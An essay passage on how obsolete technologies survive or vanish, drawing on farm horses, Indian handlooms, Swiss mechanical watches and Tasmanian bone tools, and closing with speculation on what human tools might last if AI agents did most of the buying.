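For most of the nineteenth century, new machines did not reduce the demand for horses. Brynjolfsson and McAfee, in *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?*, point out that American horse numbers kept rising while railways replaced stagecoaches and the telegraph replaced the Pony Express. USDA's *Horses and Mules*, a table of farm census results from the US Department of Agriculture, gives 4.3 million animals in 1840 and 21.6 million in 1900. The tractor reversed the trend. The right-hand column comes from Olmstead and Rhode (2001), in *Reshaping the Landscape*, who estimated how much of the pulling power on farms came from tractors:

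| Year | Horses and mules on farms | Tractors' share of pulling power |
|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 25.2 million | 11% |
| 1930 | 18.9 million | 40% |
| 1940 | 13.9 million | 65% |
| 1950 | 7.6 million | 88% |
| 1959–60 | 3.0 million | 97% |

Farms used both tractors and draft animals for decades. Early tractors could plough, but they could not weed between rows of growing crops until the Farmall of 1924. In 1940 about four-fifths of the farms with a tractor also kept horses or mules. Farmers who switched to tractors reduced demand for horses and feed, so farming with horses could remain about as cheap as farming with tractors for those who had not switched.

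Farmers began to turn away from horses and mules much earlier than the census suggests. According to Olmstead and Rhode, the total number of these animals on farms peaked in 1918, but the number old enough to work peaked in 1923. The number of young animals must therefore have been falling while the number of working age was still rising, because farmers had begun to breed fewer replacements. A tool can be in decline while it is still widely used, if its users have stopped investing in new ones.

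Sharing the work with a tractor also meant that each day of a horse's labour took more cropland, because a horse ate the produce of about three acres a year whether it worked or not. If a team of two worked 100 days a year, each day's work used 0.06 acres. If a tractor took over all but ten of those days, each remaining day used 0.6 acres. By 1956, about two-thirds of the farms that still worked horses or mules did so on fewer than ten days a year (Csorba, 1959, *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms*).

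Farmers made most of the decisions about replacing draft animals with tractors, although some southern sharecroppers worked with mules owned by the plantation's operator. Small cotton and tobacco growers kept their animals longest because they had too little land to pay for a tractor. Farmers did not lack the skill to keep horses, since looking after them was ordinary farm work.

The horse was also a source of power that a farmer could breed, feed and drive without help from a company. The Horse Association of America argued that tractors had destroyed this self-sufficiency and caused many of the farm bankruptcies of the early 1920s. Olmstead and Rhode doubt that the loss was serious. In 1955 tractors accounted for only about 6% of farmers' production and living expenses, and they freed families from the need to find hired help at the busiest times. Most farmers evidently thought the exchange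 worthwhile. But Olmstead and Rhode also estimate that without the tractor the country would have had at least 956,000 more farms in 1960, and farmers who bought tractors were not choosing to have fewer neighbours.

The land that had fed the horses went to other uses. Horses and mules, including those in cities and mines, ate the produce of 93 million acres of cropland in 1915 and 5 million in 1960. About half of the horses and mules that disappeared from farms in 1956 were fed to other animals, mostly dogs and cats.

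### Handlooms in India

In nineteenth-century India, factory yarn put most hand spinners out of work because a machine could spin many times as much as a person. Power looms had a smaller advantage over handlooms, particularly for cloth with elaborate borders or for small batches. The economic historian Tirthankar Roy has argued that many handloom weavers survived by concentrating on such cloth, buying factory yarn and adopting better handlooms. Mills, and later small workshops with power looms, still took most of the market for plain cloth.

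Millions of people still weave by hand. India's handloom census of 2019–20 counted 2.67 million weavers and 0.85 million workers in related tasks, according to NCAER's *Counting Handloom Weavers in India*. The total, 3.52 million, was about a fifth lower than the 4.33 million that the Ministry of Textiles reported from the previous census ten years earlier. Over 72% of these workers are women, according to the Indian government's Press Information Bureau (2026).

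The census figures include handlooms that survive for different reasons. The census identified weaving households by whether they had a loom, which does not show how much they earn from it. Press Information Bureau's *State/UT-wise number of handloom weavers and allied workers* lists 1.1 million of the weavers in Assam, where many women weave for their own families. Textile Value Chain's *Number and Per Capita Income of Handloom Weavers* (2020) reports that 67% of handloom households had incomes below 5,000 rupees a month, then about $70. Some of these weavers surely value the craft, but such low incomes suggest that many also lack a better job. If a networked intelligence made everyone richer, some might be happy to stop weaving.

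Buyers decided much of the outcome for handlooms by choosing between cheap cloth and patterned cloth, but government support also mattered. An Indian law of 1985 lets the government reserve certain articles, including some kinds of sari, for handlooms, and the state also pays for marketing and certifies genuine handwoven cloth. Weaving families kept the craft going, since children could learn at home on a loom that a village carpenter could repair. Handlooms are evidence that a technology can keep millions of users after losing its main market if it still does some jobs well and voters or officials want to protect it.

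### Swiss mechanical watches

A quartz watch keeps time by the vibrations of a crystal. A cheap one drifts by perhaps 15 seconds a month, while a good mechanical watch may drift by several seconds a day. After quartz watches went on sale in 1969, a mechanical watch was worse at keeping time, its main purpose, and usually cost more.

Swiss firms made over 80% of the world's watches in 1945. Commoncog's *How Swatch Saved the Swiss Watch Industry From The Quartz Crisis* reports that their output fell from 96 million watches in 1974 to 45 million in 1983, and employment from 89,000 in 1970 to 33,000 in 1985. Quartz was not the only cause. The business historian Donzé notes that Japanese companies had first competed with good mass-produced mechanical watches.

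*Mechanisms of Technology Re-emergence and Identity Change in a Mature Field* (Raffaelli, 2013), a working paper that led to a 2019 journal article, uses the recovery of the Swiss mechanical watch to examine how demand for a "dying" technology can return. Swiss firms stopped selling mechanical watches as the most accurate timekeepers and began selling them as craftsmanship, heritage and a sign of status. *The Renaissance of the Swiss Watch Industry* says Switzerland now makes only a tiny fraction of the world's watches but leads by value.

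Manufacturers abandoned many mechanical watch models, but demand from wealthy customers later gave them a reason to bring the models back. In the meantime, someone had to preserve the means of making them. Raffaelli's dissertation, *Identity and Institutional Change in a Mature Field*, partly credits the revival to "guardians", who preserved the old technology's values while changing how people saw it. The best-known example is Charles Vermot, a foreman at the watchmaker Zenith. When Zenith's American owners ordered an end to mechanical production in 1975, he hid the plans and tools for one movement in an attic, and the company used them to resume making it in the 1980s. A planner that scrapped every unprofitable tool at once would have destroyed the equipment Zenith needed to do this.

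Cheap quartz watches also helped mechanical watchmaking survive. The plastic Swatch, which went on sale in 1983, brought customers to a group that also owned old mechanical brands, and its sales partly paid to keep those brands in business.

This supports Bostrom's suggestion that people may want to do or own things for reasons other than usefulness. But the watch is a poor model for most tools. It is small, visible and easy to give as a present, and its buyers can check the time on a phone, whereas few people would pay extra for handmade infrastructure such as a water main.

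### Lost tools in Tasmania

Tasmania is a different case because no better technology arrived. Rising seas cut it off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (Henrich, 2004) reports that when Europeans came in the eighteenth century, Aboriginal Tasmanians had a toolkit of about 24 items, while people on the nearby mainland had hundreds more, including nets, boomerangs and barbed spears. The Tasmanians may never have had some of these, but they had once made bone tools. At one site, Rocky Cape, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools from 7,000 years ago, one for every fifteen from 4,000 years ago, and none from the past 3,500 years or so.

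Henrich assumed that Tasmanians were as intelligent as everybody else and looked for the cause in the number of people they could learn from. In his model, each learner tries to copy the most skilled person in a group of N. Most fall short, typically by an amount α, but their results vary by an amount β, and a few lucky learners surpass the person they copied. The average skill then changes in each generation by

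−α + β × (0.577 + ln N).

A larger group is more likely to produce an exceptional learner for the next generation to copy. Take β = 1, and compare a simple skill, with α = 6, to a harder one, with α = 8:

| | 4,000 learners | 1,000 learners |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the simple skill | +2.87 | +1.48 |
| Change in the harder skill | +0.87 | −0.52 |

When the group shrinks, the simple skill keeps improving but the harder one declines. With these numbers, the harder skill needs about 1,700 learners to avoid decline and the simple one about 230. Henrich put the number of learners for a given skill in Tasmania at roughly 800 to 1,000, which would explain why Tasmanian stone tools improved slightly while bone tools disappeared.

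In *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016), Vaesen, Collard and colleagues object that field studies of small societies mostly find people learning from their parents. Henrich had shown that learning from parents would only slow the process if people sometimes copied the best performer, but Vaesen and colleagues found in simulations that the effect disappears if people never do. They also point out that a community with fewer gifted net-makers could practise more, trade for nets or accept a smaller catch. In *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture* (2014), Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes found that population size matters much less if a tool's complexity means having many interdependent parts rather than being hard to copy.

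Experiments and field evidence also conflict. *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* reports an experiment in which people made paper planes after seeing earlier participants' designs. The planes improved over the generations when each person saw one earlier participant's plane, but not when they saw planes by two or four, perhaps because there was too much to remember. The same paper cites a review that disputes any general decline in Tasmania, where people went on making complex stone tools, clothes and canoes. Evidence from Tierra del Fuego supports Henrich. People there lived in a similar climate, had more neighbours to learn from, and made bone-tipped arrows in 14 steps with seven tools. This counts against the idea that people on cold islands have no use for such equipment, but the two places also differ in many other ways.

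The loss of bone tools is fairly well established, but its cause is uncertain. Nobody knows who decided to stop making them, if anyone did, or whether people missed them. Henrich's model is still useful as a warning about tools that people keep in reserve. If machines did all the daily repairs, too few people might practise a difficult skill to maintain it. A networked intelligence could largely prevent this by storing every design and teaching anyone who asked, which would make skills easier to copy. But this wouldn't help residents during a network failure if they needed the network to tell them how to use a stopcock.

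### Main tool, niche and luxury

All these technologies pass Kelly's test, since people elsewhere went on making bone tools after the Tasmanians stopped. Their users fared very differently:

| | Who decided | Who still wanted it | Who could maintain it | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farm horses | Farmers and landowners | Small growers, then riders | Most farmers | A shrinking niche, then recreation |
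| Handlooms | Cloth buyers, weavers and the state | Buyers of patterned cloth, and families weaving for themselves | Weaving families | A very large niche, often badly paid |
| Mechanical watches | Manufacturers, then wealthy buyers | Collectors and people who wanted status | A few skilled watchmakers | A luxury |
| Tasmanian bone tools | Unknown | Unknown | Perhaps too few people | Nothing in Tasmania |

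An old technology can remain the main tool where the new one is too expensive or unsuitable. In 1981, animals in India still supplied more power than all machines combined, according to the London Review of Books. A vastly superior designer would most threaten old technologies that survive this way, because better engineering could fix the new technology's shortcomings, such as the tractor's early inability to weed. A niche that depends on people's tastes, such as the one for patterned saris, is safer.

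An inefficient technology can survive as a luxury only if customers have money to spare for it. Hand-turned taps, for example, could remain as expensive fittings in a few houses while everyone else lost the ability to turn off their own water.

### When the buyers are not human

In the three cases where somebody sold a replacement, the buyers were people. They bought tractors because they wanted cheaper crops and less work, and they bought handwoven saris and mechanical watches because they liked wearing them. If AI agents did most of the buying, as in some of the futures that Critch and Hanson describe, they would not be buying watches to wear, so past consumer choices would be a bad guide to which tools lasted.

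The horse did not own the farm, choose the tractor or earn money to bid for the three acres that fed it. In 1983 the economist Wassily Leontief predicted that human labour would lose its importance as horses had. Brynjolfsson and McAfee reply that people, unlike horses, can own capital, vote and revolt, and that people want some services from other people. These differences are real, but on the gradual account they might not last. The economist Albrecht, in *You are not a horse*, adds that horses "basically had one job", so the comparison skips several steps between machines being able to do some human work and people having none left. A vastly superior intelligence might leave people with no work, though present systems have not. Many horses could still do light work, but comparative advantage did not save most of them because farmers had better uses for the land.

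Farmers came to need fewer collars, hay barns and water troughs because they kept fewer horses, not because someone had invented better versions. Tools built for people, such as taps and handrails, could become rare in the same way under a system that did not provide for people.

The number of horses later recovered somewhat. Olmstead and Rhode cite a government survey that counted 5.3 million in the United States at the start of 1999, with more on farms than in 1960. Almost all were kept for recreation. People like horses, so they pay for the fields, stables and saddles, and they decide how many horses there will be.
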